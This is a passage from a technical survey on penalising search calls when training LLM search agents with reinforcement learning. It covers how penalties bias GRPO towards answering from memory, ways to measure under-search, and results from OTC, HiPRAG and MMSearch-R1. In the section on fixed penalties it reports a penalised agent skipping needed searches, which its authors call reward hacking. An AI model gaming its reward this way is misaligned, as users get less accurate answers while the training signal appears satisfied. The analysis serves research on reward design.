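The update also makes the three successful searches less likely, although each led to a correct answer. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct attempt can also receive a negative advantage in mixed groups when the reward combines correctness with other terms.

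If the fourth attempt drew on solid knowledge, this is what the developer wanted. If it was a lucky guess, the update rewards guessing. Over many groups, bad guesses should cancel out the lucky ones, but GRPO's scaling distorts the balance. Suppose that searching always gives the right answer and that one attempt in each group of four answers from memory. When that attempt is right, its advantage is $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. When it is wrong, the rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0, and its advantage is $-\sqrt{3}$. On average it gets

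$$\sqrt{3}\,p_0 - \sqrt{3}\,(1 - p_0) = \sqrt{3}\,(2p_0 - 1)$$

which is positive as soon as $p_0$ exceeds 0.5. By expected reward, answering from memory should pay only when $p_0$ exceeds 0.95. An agent that is right 60% of the time from memory, and always right after a search, would be pushed towards memory by a penalty of any size.

The threshold rises to about 0.63 when two of the four attempts skip the search and 0.66 when three do, but it stays far below 0.95. Without a penalty, the attempt from memory could never gain on average, because its advantage would be 0 when right and −1.73 when wrong. These thresholds are calculated from GRPO's formula, not taken from published results. They don't apply to PPO, which doesn't compare attempts in groups, but the break-even conditions do.

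### How the habit spreads and persists

An agent uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one question changes its behaviour on others. Even under a multiplicative penalty, repeated updates against searching on easy questions can therefore make the agent search less on hard ones. Hard questions produce few updates in favour of searching, because a group with no correct answer has no effect, and a group in which every attempt searched provides no comparison with not searching.

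Cui and colleagues offer some evidence of such spreading from agents that use visual tools. They trained with an outcome reward and no penalty, and varied the mix of training questions. With the standard mix, the agent called a tool on 45.2% of test questions. When they quadrupled the weight of the training questions on which tools had made answers worse, that share fell to 6.9%, and average accuracy on visual perception benchmarks fell from 82.6% to 77.3%. Apparently the agent had learned to avoid tools in general, including where they would have helped. A search penalty could have a similar effect by making tool use earn less reward on a large part of the training questions, though Cui and colleagues did not test one.

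The habit of not searching can last because once all the attempts in a group call a tool, or none do, the advantages give no information about which is better. If a search agent searches on 5% of its attempts, 77% of its groups of five contain no search at all. If a question needs two searches and the agent makes both on only 1% of its attempts, 95% of groups contain no such attempt. Even when a group does contain one, the update can favour it only if it ends in a correct answer. The agent also gets less practice at writing queries, which may lower $p_s$ and make searching even less worthwhile. The term that keeps the policy near its reference model could counteract this, but it is weak in Search-R1.

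A penalty may well look successful early in training. For mathematical reasoning without a search engine, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with response length, peaks, and then levels off or declines. A model that starts past the peak can therefore shorten its responses without losing accuracy. But once responses become shorter than the model needs, accuracy collapses, according to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025). Searching probably has a similar threshold. In the perfume example, the model can drop the third search and still find the answer, but it can't drop the second. A fixed penalty per search gives it the same incentive to drop either one.

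### The argument that accuracy is safe

However, Wang and colleagues take a theoretical argument from Arora and Zanette that if every question has a correct response and the model can learn any behaviour, the policy with the highest expected reward always answers correctly.

A model can write any text, so one possible response to the perfume question states "McComb, Mississippi" without a search. Under OTC's reward, that response earns 1, more than any response with a search. The same holds for every other question, so the ideal policy is an agent that knows every answer and never searches. The argument that this policy preserves accuracy depends on assuming that the model needs no outside information, which a search agent cannot assume about new questions.

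A penalty can reward never searching more than always searching, even when searching would give perfect accuracy. Take an agent that is always right after two searches and right 75% of the time from memory. Under OTC-PPO, always searching earns a reward of 0.71, while never searching earns 0.75. The ideal policy would do better than both by searching only on the 25% of questions that the agent's memory gets wrong, but the agent would have to know exactly which questions those are.

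Experiments also show a trade-off between shorter responses and accuracy, although the proof implies none at any penalty strength $\alpha$ below 1. When Arora and Zanette trained reasoning models at strengths from 0.05 to 0.4, accuracy dropped most at 0.4. They suspect this happened because responses shrank too fast for the model to adapt. At a strength of 0.1, their 7-billion-parameter model shortened its reasoning on a set of mathematics problems by 30% and lost 1% in accuracy.

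Multiplying the whole reward by a constant changes neither the best possible policy nor any break-even point, but it can change the policy that training finds. Wang and colleagues tested this with OTC-PPO. With a constant of 1, their 7-billion-parameter agent answered 44.6% of Natural Questions correctly with 1.04 searches per question. With a constant of 2, it answered only 35.4% correctly and used more searches, 1.57 per question. They think the larger constant made a single search change the reward so much that the desired behaviour became harder to learn.

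### Why a count penalty changes the best policy

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to steer how a model reaches its goal, and a search penalty is one example. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added terms leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, potential-based shaping, gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

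$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. For a search agent, the state is everything in the trajectory so far. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and it is 1 if they count in full.

With $\gamma = 1$, summing these terms along a trajectory cancels every potential except the first and the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that, for tasks that end, the guarantee relies on an absorbing state, a final state that the agent never leaves. If all trajectories finish there and its potential is 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, where $s_0$ is the starting state, here the question. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that this kind of shaping shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same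 amount, so their ranking does not change.

A search-count penalty almost fits this form. Let the potential be $-\lambda$ times the number of searches so far. Each search then lowers the potential by $\lambda$, so the agent loses $\lambda$, as it does under the additive penalty. But when the agent answers after $n$ searches, the potential returns from $-\lambda n$ to 0, and the agent receives $+\lambda n$, which cancels the whole penalty. The penalties that developers use leave out this final reward. Each policy loses $\lambda$ times its average number of searches, so policies that search more lose more, and the ranking can change. This application to search is derived from the theorem and is not a result of Ng and colleagues.

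*Robusta* (2021) also restates the theorem's converse, that for any added term without the potential-based form, some environment and reward exist for which no policy that is best with the term is best without it. A search penalty without this form doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the form is necessary only if the guarantee has to hold without further assumptions about the task. For an additive penalty, the break-even condition supplies such an assumption. The penalty is safe on a question if the searches that question needs raise the chance of a correct answer by more than $\lambda k$. The theorem deals with added terms, so it doesn't directly cover a multiplicative penalty, for which the corresponding condition is $g\,p_s > p_0$.

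Restoring the refund would not solve the problem either, because potential-based shaping keeps every optimal policy optimal. Under an outcome reward, a policy that always runs the unnecessary third search in the perfume example is one of those optimal policies. To make the shorter trajectory strictly better, the developer has to use a term without the potential-based form, which means giving up the general guarantee that accuracy will not suffer.

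## How under-search is measured

A search-count penalty is not guaranteed to preserve accuracy, so developers have to test the trained agent for under-search. Counting searches is not enough, because the count doesn't show whether the agent searched on the questions that required it. Suppose two agents each make 100 searches on 100 questions, and each can answer half of the questions from memory. The first searches twice on every question it doesn't know and never on the rest. The second searches twice on every question it already knows and guesses at the rest. Both average one search per question, but the second never searches when it needs to.

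*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, measures what each call contributed. Its effective interaction rate is the share of calls that helped, averaged over the tasks that the agent completed. This rate separates useful calls from repeated and failed ones, but it doesn't account for searches that the agent should have made and didn't.

Another option is to compare the number of searches with the number of facts a question combines, known as its hops. *Search Wisely* did this for R1-Searcher on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset. The agent made fewer searches than hops on 21.8% of the questions and answered about 13% of those correctly, compared with 32% when the two numbers matched. Under-search may explain part of this gap, but questions with more hops are also harder, and an agent can more easily make fewer searches than hops on them. Fewer searches can also be enough,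 as the correct answers show, for instance when the agent already knows one of the facts.

### Counting wrong steps

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, measure under-search inside the trajectory. Their agent writes its reasoning as a series of separate steps, and each step either includes a search or does without one. They then calculate two rates over all the trajectories in a test:

$$\text{over-search rate} = \frac{\text{unnecessary search steps}}{\text{all search steps}} \qquad \text{under-search rate} = \frac{\text{wrong non-search steps}}{\text{all non-search steps}}$$

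Language models judge each step. To test a search step, the agent's own model answers the query as a standalone question, without search results. If GPT-4.1 mini finds that this answer agrees with the conclusion the agent reached after searching, the step counts as over-search. For a non-search step, GPT-5 mini checks whether the statements are true and whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning. If either check fails, the step counts as under-search. Wu and colleagues inspected 200 trajectories by hand and found the judges right on 98.3% of over-search decisions and 95.6% of under-search decisions.

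The judges apply the definitions reliably, but the definition of under-search is loose. Suppose an agent has found two people's birth dates but names the wrong person as the elder. This counts as under-search because the step is wrong, even though another search would not have helped. A correct step does not count, even if it is incomplete or a lucky guess. Wu and colleagues exclude correct but incomplete steps on purpose, because completeness depends on the agent's whole plan and penalising correct steps would encourage over-search.

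*MetaRAG* (2026) gives its judge more inputs: the question, the retrieved evidence, the agent's reasoning and answer, and the reference answer. The judge uses these to assess whether the agent answered too early, so it can catch an agent that stopped with a fact still missing. But its instructions also cover cases where the agent misused evidence in a way that should have prompted another search, so some reasoning errors are still counted as under-search.

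A wrong answer is weak evidence of under-search. *SearchAuditor* (2026) traced the failures of eight agents on long search tasks and found that only 22.8% occurred because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. More often the agent mishandled what it had found, for example by losing track of candidate answers. Missing evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures in the agents that made few tool calls and 16% to 19% in those that made many, so a wrong answer is somewhat stronger evidence of under-search if the agent rarely searches.

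The under-search rate can also fall when under-searching gets worse, because its denominator, the number of non-search steps, grows as the agent searches less. Suppose an agent has 100 search steps and 10 non-search steps, and gets 4 of the non-search steps wrong. Its under-search rate is 40%. After training with a penalty, it handles all 100 former search steps from memory and gets 30 of them wrong. The rate falls to 34 out of 110, or 31%, even though the number of wrong steps made without a search has risen from 4 to 34. Reporting the number of wrong non-search steps per question would show this increase.

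When an agent searches at almost every step, the denominator of the under-search rate can be tiny. One of Wu and colleagues' baselines has an under-search rate of 33.3% on Natural Questions, 66.7% on both TriviaQA and MuSiQue, and 0% on Bamboogle. These are all multiples of one third, so each rate is probably based on only a few steps.

### Under-search without a penalty

*Search Wisely*, an earlier paper from the same group, applied similar rates to the 7-billion-parameter versions of R1-Searcher and Search-R1 on four multi-hop datasets. To test a search step, it cut the trajectory off just before the query and had the agent answer from its internal knowledge and the results of earlier searches. Search-R1 gave an equivalent answer on 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher on 20.2%, so those searches were avoidable. For each non-search step, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer, and another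 model compared it with the agent's. The two answers did not match on 63% of R1-Searcher's non-search steps and 34% of Search-R1's.

Neither agent had been trained with a search-count penalty, so an under-search rate of 34% in a penalised agent would not show that the penalty had caused harm. Showing that would require comparing the rate with that of the same model trained in the same way without the penalty.

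The 63% is not the share of questions on which R1-Searcher searched too little. It made at least as many searches as there were hops on every Bamboogle question and on 78% of MuSiQue questions. Some of its wrong steps were probably reasoning errors, and others may reflect mistakes in GPT-4o's reference answers, which *Search Wisely* assumes are high quality.

### Whether the agent searched at all

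The share of questions on which an agent searches at least once is easy to calculate and needs no judge. It immediately reveals a collapse like the one in *MultiAgent-OPD*, where the agent stopped searching. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) treats a trajectory without a search as deficient if the question needed outside information. Trajectories with this fault, or with repeated or invalid queries, were markedly less accurate than the rest.

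But a single search is enough to pass this test. On the perfume question, an agent that looks up the singer and then guesses her birthplace counts as having searched. The share is also hard to interpret without knowing which questions the model can answer from memory. Tang and colleagues restricted it to those questions, and found that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent searched on 82.8% of them and HiPRAG's agent searched on all of them. The equivalent measure of under-search would be how often the model answers without searching when it does not know the answer. Tang and colleagues report accuracy, search count and two kinds of over-search, but not this figure.

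### Running each question with and without search

A more direct way to find out whether a question needs a search is to run it both ways. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) does this for tools in general, by crossing the model's correctness without a tool against its correctness with one. For search, the four outcomes are:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without search** | Search is unnecessary | Search does harm |
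| **Wrong without search** | Search is needed | Search does not help |

The evaluator then checks whether the model searches when it is free to choose. Under-search means not searching on a question in the "needed" cell, so errors that a search would not have fixed no longer count. On GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems, with a calculator as the tool, GPT-5.5 was among three models that skipped many beneficial calls. However, calling more often is not always better, since the calculator corrected only 10 of Llama 3.2's answers and made 219 correct ones wrong.

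A question can end up in the wrong cell by chance. If a model answers a question correctly half the time with or without search, one run of each kind will make search look necessary in 25% of cases, even though it makes no difference. Repeating the runs reduces this error but multiplies the compute needed.

If a penalised agent has learned to ignore the search engine, it will answer from memory even when search is available, and hardly any question will appear to need a search. The evaluator therefore has to force the agent to search, or use an agent trained without the penalty to judge which questions need a search.

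Xie and colleagues (EACL 2026) estimate the minimum sufficient search count, the fewest searches with which the current model answers a given question correctly. They cut a successful trajectory short and have the model answer after only some of its searches. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. The method works only on questions that the model got right, so it misses every question on which the model searched too little and failed.

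### Splitting accuracy by difficulty

Under-search should lower accuracy most on questions that need several searches, and an overall average can hide this. *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model make a fixed number of searches before answering. On Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, accuracy was close to its peak after one search. On Bamboogle's multi-hop questions, getting that close took up to three. An agent that always stopped after one search would do well on Natural Questions and badly on Bamboogle, but its average accuracy would fall only slightly if most of the test questions were the easier kind.

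The number of hops is only a rough guide to difficulty. An agent may have to look up a single fact about an obscure person, yet know both facts in a two-hop question about a celebrity. Sorting questions by how often the model answers them without search comes closer to measuring how much they require it. However, a penalty could also lower accuracy on hard questions by shortening the agent's reasoning. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence of under-search only if the agent also searched less on those questions.

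### When better efficiency means worse answers

Many papers combine accuracy and cost in one number. Xie and colleagues designed one such measure, tokens per correctness, to detect over-search. It is the token cost per correct response, and it cannot detect under-search. Their models scored better on it without search, even though they got fewer answerable questions right. Xie and colleagues also point out that no single threshold for over-search suits every use, since a medical diagnosis can justify more searching than a casual chat.

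Tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of searches, has the same weakness to a greater degree because searches are the only thing it counts against an agent. The table shows three imaginary agents on the same 100 questions.

| Agent | Correct answers | Searches | Tool productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches twice on every question | 80 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Searches once on every question | 65 | 100 | 0.65 |
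| Searches once on every tenth question | 45 | 10 | 4.50 |

Productivity rises elevenfold while accuracy falls from 80% to 45%. For an agent that never searches, the measure is not even defined.

Real agents can also score higher on search efficiency while answering fewer questions correctly. Sun and colleagues report this measure, which is accuracy divided by the average number of searches. HiPRAG's 7-billion-parameter agent scored 28.9 and a Search-R1 agent of the same size scored 21.1, but HiPRAG answered 35.9% of questions correctly, while Search-R1 answered 46.8% correctly.

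### Why scores from different papers do not compare

That 35.9% is one of three very different scores reported for HiPRAG's 7-billion-parameter agent. Wu and colleagues, who developed HiPRAG, report 67.2%, and Tang and colleagues report 49.8%. All three papers used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, an E5 search engine and three passages per search, so something else must explain the differences.

Part of the difference comes from how the averages were calculated. The plain mean of Wu and colleagues' results on their seven datasets is 61.7%, so their 67.2% average probably gives larger datasets more weight, although they do not say so. Sun and colleagues left out MuSiQue, the hardest of the seven for this agent. The last column below compares the three papers by the plain mean over the six datasets they share.

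| Source | How it marks answers | Reported score | Plain mean, six shared datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reference answer appears anywhere in the reply | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4 judges whether the answers are equivalent | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Reply matches the reference answer exactly | 35.9% | 35.9% |

The choice of datasets therefore explains none of the gap, but the difference in scoring rules probably explains much of it. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a HiPRAG agent gives a singer's birthplace in two full sentences. Their rule marks this correct, but exact match would mark it wrong. Their rule can also be too generous, since a reply that lists several candidates passes if one of them is right. The gap between their scores and Tang and colleagues' ranges from 2 points on TriviaQA to 28 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so no fixed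 correction would convert one set of scores into the other.

The papers may not have tested the same agent. Wu and colleagues trained two main 7-billion-parameter versions. The 67.2% is for the version trained with GRPO, and the PPO version scored 64.5%. Tang and colleagues do not specify which version they used, and Sun and colleagues say only that they reproduced the baselines independently. On the six shared datasets, Tang and colleagues' copy averaged 2.1 searches per question and Sun and colleagues' copy averaged 1.4, which suggests a difference in the agent or in how each group ran it.

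Over-search rates vary as much. Wu and colleagues claim that HiPRAG, which rewards good decisions about when to search, cut over-search from more than 27% in earlier work to 2.3%. The 27% appears to be *Search Wisely*'s figure for Search-R1, measured with a different procedure on fewer datasets. Under HiPRAG's own procedure, the rate fell from 5.2% for the same model trained without the extra reward to 2.3% with it. Tang and colleagues, who adapted that procedure, put HiPRAG's rate at 19.5%.

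Even the ranking of two agents can differ between papers. Tang and colleagues place HiPRAG's 7-billion-parameter agent 7 points above Search-R1 in accuracy, while Sun and colleagues place it 6 to 11 points below, depending on the version of Search-R1. A comparison isolates the effect of a penalty only if the agents trained with and without it have the same starting model, test questions and scoring method.

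## What happened when search agents were trained with penalties

Many developers have trained search agents with a penalty, but few have also trained the same model on the same data without it. Three papers make this comparison, and in each the agent pressured to search less was less accurate, though in one by only half a point. Other papers report agents that searched far less and answered about as well. Most of these papers changed other parts of the training along with the penalty, so it is harder to tell what the penalty did.

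### A fixed penalty for every search

Before designing their own method, Tang and colleagues trained one search agent on an outcome reward alone and another with an added fixed penalty on its searches. The penalized agent's searches fell sharply, and its accuracy stayed below that of the outcome-only agent. Its training collapsed around step 250. They attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the agent skipping searches it needed, which they regard as reward hacking.

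In the same analysis, Tang and colleagues tracked the share of questions the model could answer without searching. It was 12.7% at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300, so around the time of the collapse, an agent that never searched would have got roughly three quarters of the questions wrong.

The model had so little knowledge to draw on that answering from memory should rarely have earned more reward than searching, unless the penalty was large. The other possible cause is how GRPO treats groups in which every attempt is wrong. If wrong answers incur the penalty, an additive penalty of any size favours the attempt with the fewest searches in such a group. Tang and colleagues report neither the size of their penalty nor whether it applied to wrong answers, so their experiment cannot show which cause was responsible. GRPO runs also sometimes collapse without any penalty, as Search-R1's did, so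 the collapse is weaker evidence against the penalty than the fall in searches and accuracy is.

### A 10% reduction for searching at all

Yan and colleagues tested a much milder penalty and published more detailed results. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on 6,549 questions about pictures from news sites. About two thirds were questions the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts without a tool.

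The agents had the same data and tools and differed only in their reward. The outcome-only agent got 90% of its reward for a correct answer and 10% for correct format. The penalised agent had the same reward but lost a tenth of the correctness portion if it searched at all. This is the more likely interpretation of the MMSearch-R1 penalty. A third agent had Yan and colleagues' own reward, which also gave credit for correctly deciding whether to search.

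The table gives each agent's accuracy and, in brackets, the share of questions on which it searched at least once. The last column gives the accuracy of the untrained model without tools.

| Benchmark | Questions | Outcome only | Penalised | Yan and colleagues' reward | Untrained, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 1,800 | 61.6% (99.9%) | 56.9% (83.4%) | 62.4% (88.1%) | 20.9% |
| InfoSeek | 2,000 | 52.1% (100%) | 49.7% (83.2%) | 55.3% (90.3%) | 23.9% |
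| SimpleVQA | 1,013 | 58.5% (99.0%) | 54.7% (63.4%) | 58.6% (74.7%) | 30.4% |
| LiveVQA | 2,384 | 32.3% (100%) | 29.1% (88.4%) | 32.5% (94.0%) | 8.3% |
| MMSearch | 171 | 58.5% (100%) | 48.2% (91.2%) | 55.2% (96.7%) | 7.2% |

The penalised agent was less accurate than the outcome-only agent on all five benchmarks, by 4.9 points on average. The gap was widest on MMSearch, at 10.3 points, but that benchmark is small and the gap amounts to about 18 questions.

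The problem would not have been apparent from the number of searches alone. The penalised agent answered without searching on 16.6% of FVQA-test, 36.6% of SimpleVQA and 8.8% of MMSearch, close to the share of each benchmark that the untrained model could answer from memory. If it had skipped searching on exactly the questions it knew, it should have lost little accuracy, so it presumably also skipped searching on some that it did not know.

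Skipping a search also lowered accuracy more on some benchmarks than on others. On SimpleVQA, where the model knows the most, the penalised agent lost about one correct answer for every nine questions on which it stopped searching. On LiveVQA, it lost more than one for every four. On MMSearch, the loss of accuracy was larger than the share of questions on which it stopped searching, so skipped searches cannot explain the whole loss. The agent may also have stopped too early on questions where it did search, or written worse queries. Some of the gap may also be chance, since MMSearch has only 171 questions.

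Yan and colleagues conclude that a penalty can produce a "tool-shy" agent. Two of their other experiments are a reason for caution, because accuracy fell in both without any reduction in searching. In one, they gave a bonus for every trajectory with a search, even an unnecessary one. That agent searched on nearly every question and still averaged 3.8 points less than the outcome-only agent. In the other, they slightly shifted the weights in their own reward. The amount of searching barely changed, but average accuracy fell by 3.3 points. They describe their agent as stable under this change. The 4.9 points lost with the penalty are only slightly more than either of these losses, and the table has only one result for each reward. Repeated training runs would show how much of the gap is due to the penalty.

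Yan and colleagues' penalised agent seems to reproduce the original MMSearch-R1 fairly well. When they ran the released MMSearch-R1 model in their own framework, it averaged 46.9% over the same benchmarks, close to the penalised agent's 47.7%.

### Discouraging only one of the two faults

Neither of these comparisons measured under-search directly. Wu and colleagues did so in an ablation of HiPRAG, removing parts of the method to see what each contributed. HiPRAG adds a bonus to the reward for a correct, well-formatted answer. The bonus grows with the share of steps in which the agent either searched for something it did not know or got the step right without searching. For the ablation, they trained one agent whose bonus counted only search steps and another whose bonus counted only non-search steps. All four agents below started from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained with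 PPO, and the figures are averages over seven datasets.

| Bonus | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| For avoiding over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| For avoiding under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| For avoiding both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Unlike a search-count penalty, the over-search bonus is not reduced by searches whose queries the model could not have answered by itself, so in principle the agent loses nothing by making them. Even so, the under-search rate rose by 5.2 points, probably because the agent has to guess in advance which searches will count as necessary. If it drops a doubtful search, it avoids the risk of a lower bonus, and a mistake in the step that replaces the search lowers the reward only if the final answer is also wrong.

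However, accuracy fell by only half a point, and the under-search rate can shift merely because the agent takes more or fewer steps without searching. The benefit of discouraging under-search is clearer. The bonus for this alone raised accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 4.8 for the full method. The agent without a bonus made few unnecessary searches, but nearly half of its steps without a search were wrong, so it had more to gain from correcting those steps than from searching less.

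Even here, a lower under-search rate did not mean higher accuracy. The agent with both bonuses had more than twice the under-search rate of the agent discouraged only from under-searching, but it was slightly more accurate. An agent can lower its under-search rate by searching at nearly every step, which does not necessarily improve its answers.

### OTC's large reductions

The best-known evidence that penalties can work comes from OTC, in which Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy. They trained penalised agents of two sizes with two algorithms and compared each with a Search-R1 agent they trained themselves. The next table gives accuracy on five of their seven datasets, with the average number of searches in brackets. Most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA are about a single fact, while the other three datasets consist of multi-hop questions.

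| Agent | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO, Search-R1 | 40.3% (1.74) | 56.6% (1.58) | 27.9% (1.72) | 25.8% (1.68) | 5.1% (1.92) |
| 3B, PPO, OTC | 35.5% (1.01) | 55.1% (1.01) | 26.0% (1.03) | 23.5% (1.05) | 4.5% (1.05) |
| 3B, GRPO, Search-R1 | 40.4% (1.43) | 58.7% (1.46) | 31.2% (1.80) | 25.7% (1.99) | 8.4% (2.26) |
| 3B, GRPO, OTC | 44.4% (1.01) | 60.8% (1.05) | 36.5% (1.39) | 34.1% (1.56) | 12.4% (1.73) |
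| 7B, PPO, Search-R1 | 44.9% (3.28) | 59.6% (3.35) | 38.0% (3.74) | 32.6% (4.12) | 13.5% (4.29) |
| 7B, PPO, OTC | 44.6% (1.04) | 62.3% (1.07) | 38.3% (1.46) | 36.3% (1.87) | 15.2% (1.94) |
| 7B, GRPO, Search-R1 | 39.9% (1.70) | 57.8% (1.70) | 34.1% (2.11) | 34.0% (2.52) | 13.0% (2.62) |
| 7B, GRPO, OTC | 44.4% (0.99) | 59.7% (0.43) | 36.6% (1.01) | 31.1% (0.94) | 13.0% (1.22) |

On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with PPO made 68.3% fewer searches, down from 3.28 per question to 1.04. This is the best result for any penalty discussed here. The agent lost 0.3 points on Natural Questions and gained on the other four datasets. It also adjusted to the question, searching about once for a single fact and nearly twice on the harder multi-hop datasets.

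But the Search-R1 agent it replaced made many unnecessary searches that could be cut. It averaged more than three on questions that usually need one, and slightly exceeded the stated limit of four on two of the datasets.

The 3-billion-parameter PPO agent, which started from fewer than two searches per question, did much worse. It ended up searching almost exactly once per question, even on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. Accuracy dropped on all five datasets, including by 4.8 points on Natural Questions. A model of this size that retrieves once and then answers, without reinforcement learning, scores 34.8% on Natural Questions and 25.5% on HotpotQA. The penalised agent scored only slightly higher, at 35.5% and 26.0%, so the penalty had removed nearly all the benefit of being able to search repeatedly.

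OTC-PPO's reward favoured searching less, even though accuracy fell. Under its formula, a correct answer earns 0.87 after one search and 0.71 after two. Calculated from the published averages on Natural Questions, the Search-R1 agent would have earned about 0.30 per question, with 1.74 searches and 40.3% accuracy. The penalised agent would have earned about 0.31, with one search and 35.5% accuracy. The extra searches made about one more answer in twenty correct, but the penalty for them outweighed that gain. This suggests that the penalised agent learned the behaviour its reward favoured.

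The two GRPO agents were trained with a different reward, which compares the number of searches in each correct attempt with the fewest that have led to a correct answer on the same question. The smaller agent searched less than the Search-R1 agent and was more accurate on all five datasets, by 8.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of this improvement may have come from steadier training, since Wang and colleagues found that their method delayed the collapse GRPO is prone to. They also changed the prompt, which may have contributed.

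The larger GRPO agent shows the risk of searching too little. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it averaged 0.94 searches per question, although the questions require at least two facts, and its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%. That average means it did not search at all on at least 6% of the questions. On TriviaQA, it did not search on at least 57% of the questions, yet its accuracy rose by 1.9 points. The agent could answer many TriviaQA questions without searching, so skipping those searches was reasonable, but it seems to have carried this behavior over to questions that required searching.

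Choosing GRPO over PPO would not by itself explain the loss on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without the penalties, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent trained with GRPO scored 1.4 points higher than the one trained with PPO. With the penalties, the GRPO agent scored 5.2 points lower than the PPO agent and made half as many searches. The gap was larger on Bamboogle, a small set of multi-hop questions, where the OTC agent trained with GRPO got 25.0% right with 0.78 searches and the one trained with PPO got 39.1% right with 1.83. The published Bamboogle figures for the larger Search-R1 agent trained with GRPO cannot serve as a baseline, because they are identical to the smaller agent's and are probably a copying error.

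The way the GRPO version sets its search targets may have contributed. Wang and colleagues set the target for each question to the fewest searches found across repeated passes through the training data. If the agent once guesses the right answer without searching, the target for that question becomes zero and stays there. The agent then earns less than the full reward whenever it looks the answer up. A larger model stores more facts, so it probably makes more lucky guesses, which would lower more of the targets. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

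Agents with the same average accuracy can also differ on individual questions. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent was right and the Search-R1 agent wrong on 6.5% of questions, and the reverse happened on 6.9%. Any two training runs would differ to some extent, so the penalty probably didn't cause all of these differences.

### Other agents that searched less and stayed accurate

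Song and colleagues report a similar success with R1-Searcher++, which gives a bonus to the correct attempt with the fewest searches. On four multi-hop datasets, it averaged 1.61 searches, compared with 2.30 for the earlier R1-Searcher. GPT-4o-mini judged 55.2% of its answers correct, compared with 52.9% of R1-Searcher's. The two had nearly equal F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer.

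The bonus accounts for only about half of the saving in searches. R1-Searcher++ is also first trained on worked examples that mix remembered and retrieved facts, and it has a mechanism that teaches the model to memorise what it retrieves. When Song and colleagues removed just the bonus, searches rose from 1.74 to 1.91 on Bamboogle and from 2.06 to 2.37 on MuSiQue, still below R1-Searcher's 2.17 and 2.61. Judged accuracy fell by 2.4 points on Bamboogle and 0.4 on MuSiQue, differences of only three and two questions respectively. The bonus appears to have saved roughly a tenth of the searches without reducing accuracy.

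The bonus also left the agent free to search more when searching helped. During training, the number of searches dipped slightly, then climbed for a long time and levelled off. In the final tests, the agent averaged 1.41 searches on questions it got right and 1.78 on questions it got wrong. R1-Searcher had a similar gap, with averages of 2.16 and 2.52. If the bonus had taught the agent to give up on hard questions, this gap should have narrowed or reversed.

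The evidence for MMSearch-R1 is weaker. Wu and colleagues compared their penalised agent with the same model before reinforcement learning, made to search exactly twice on every question. The agent used 67.1% of the searches available to it and averaged 54.6% accuracy over five benchmarks, while the original model used all of them and averaged 51.6%. But training also taught the agent to write better queries and make better use of the results, so it could have scored higher than the original model even if searching too little had cut into its gains.

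The agent did search more on the benchmark where the untrained model did worse. It used 42.5% of the searches available to it on SimpleVQA, where the untrained model answers 38.4% of questions correctly without help, and 88.5% on MMSearch, where that model answers only 12.8%.

Wu and colleagues did not report the benchmark accuracy of their version without the penalty, so their results don't show whether the penalty did harm. Those results are compatible with the loss that Yan and colleagues found when they tested the same kind of penalty against an outcome reward.

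A penalty can also have too little effect. In another experiment, they kept the penalty but trained the agent on data without a balanced mix of questions that did and did not require a search. This agent came to search almost all the time, as the one without a penalty had. The balanced set had about 3,400 questions that required a search and 1,600 that did not. Yan and colleagues' data had nearly the same proportions, so the mix of questions does not explain why the two groups reached different conclusions about the penalty.

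Hashemi and colleagues penalised tokens or estimated time instead of searches. Their Dynamic Search-R1 cut the time the language model needs by about 16% to 20% and raised exact-match accuracy by about 5% on average. The agent can also choose how many documents to read, so the penalty is again only one of several changes. This choice gives the agent a safer way to save tokens and time, because it can read fewer documents per search instead of skipping the search.

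### Searching less, but rarely not at all

None of OTC's search agents avoided searching altogether, although Wu and colleagues cite OTC in the HiPRAG paper when they warn that a penalised model may learn to do so. The lowest average in OTC's results is 0.43 searches, on TriviaQA, and the same agent searched more than twice as often on multi-hop questions. Yan and colleagues' penalised agent still searched on at least 63% of the questions in every benchmark. Of the penalised runs, the one by Tang and colleagues that collapsed came closest to avoiding search altogether.

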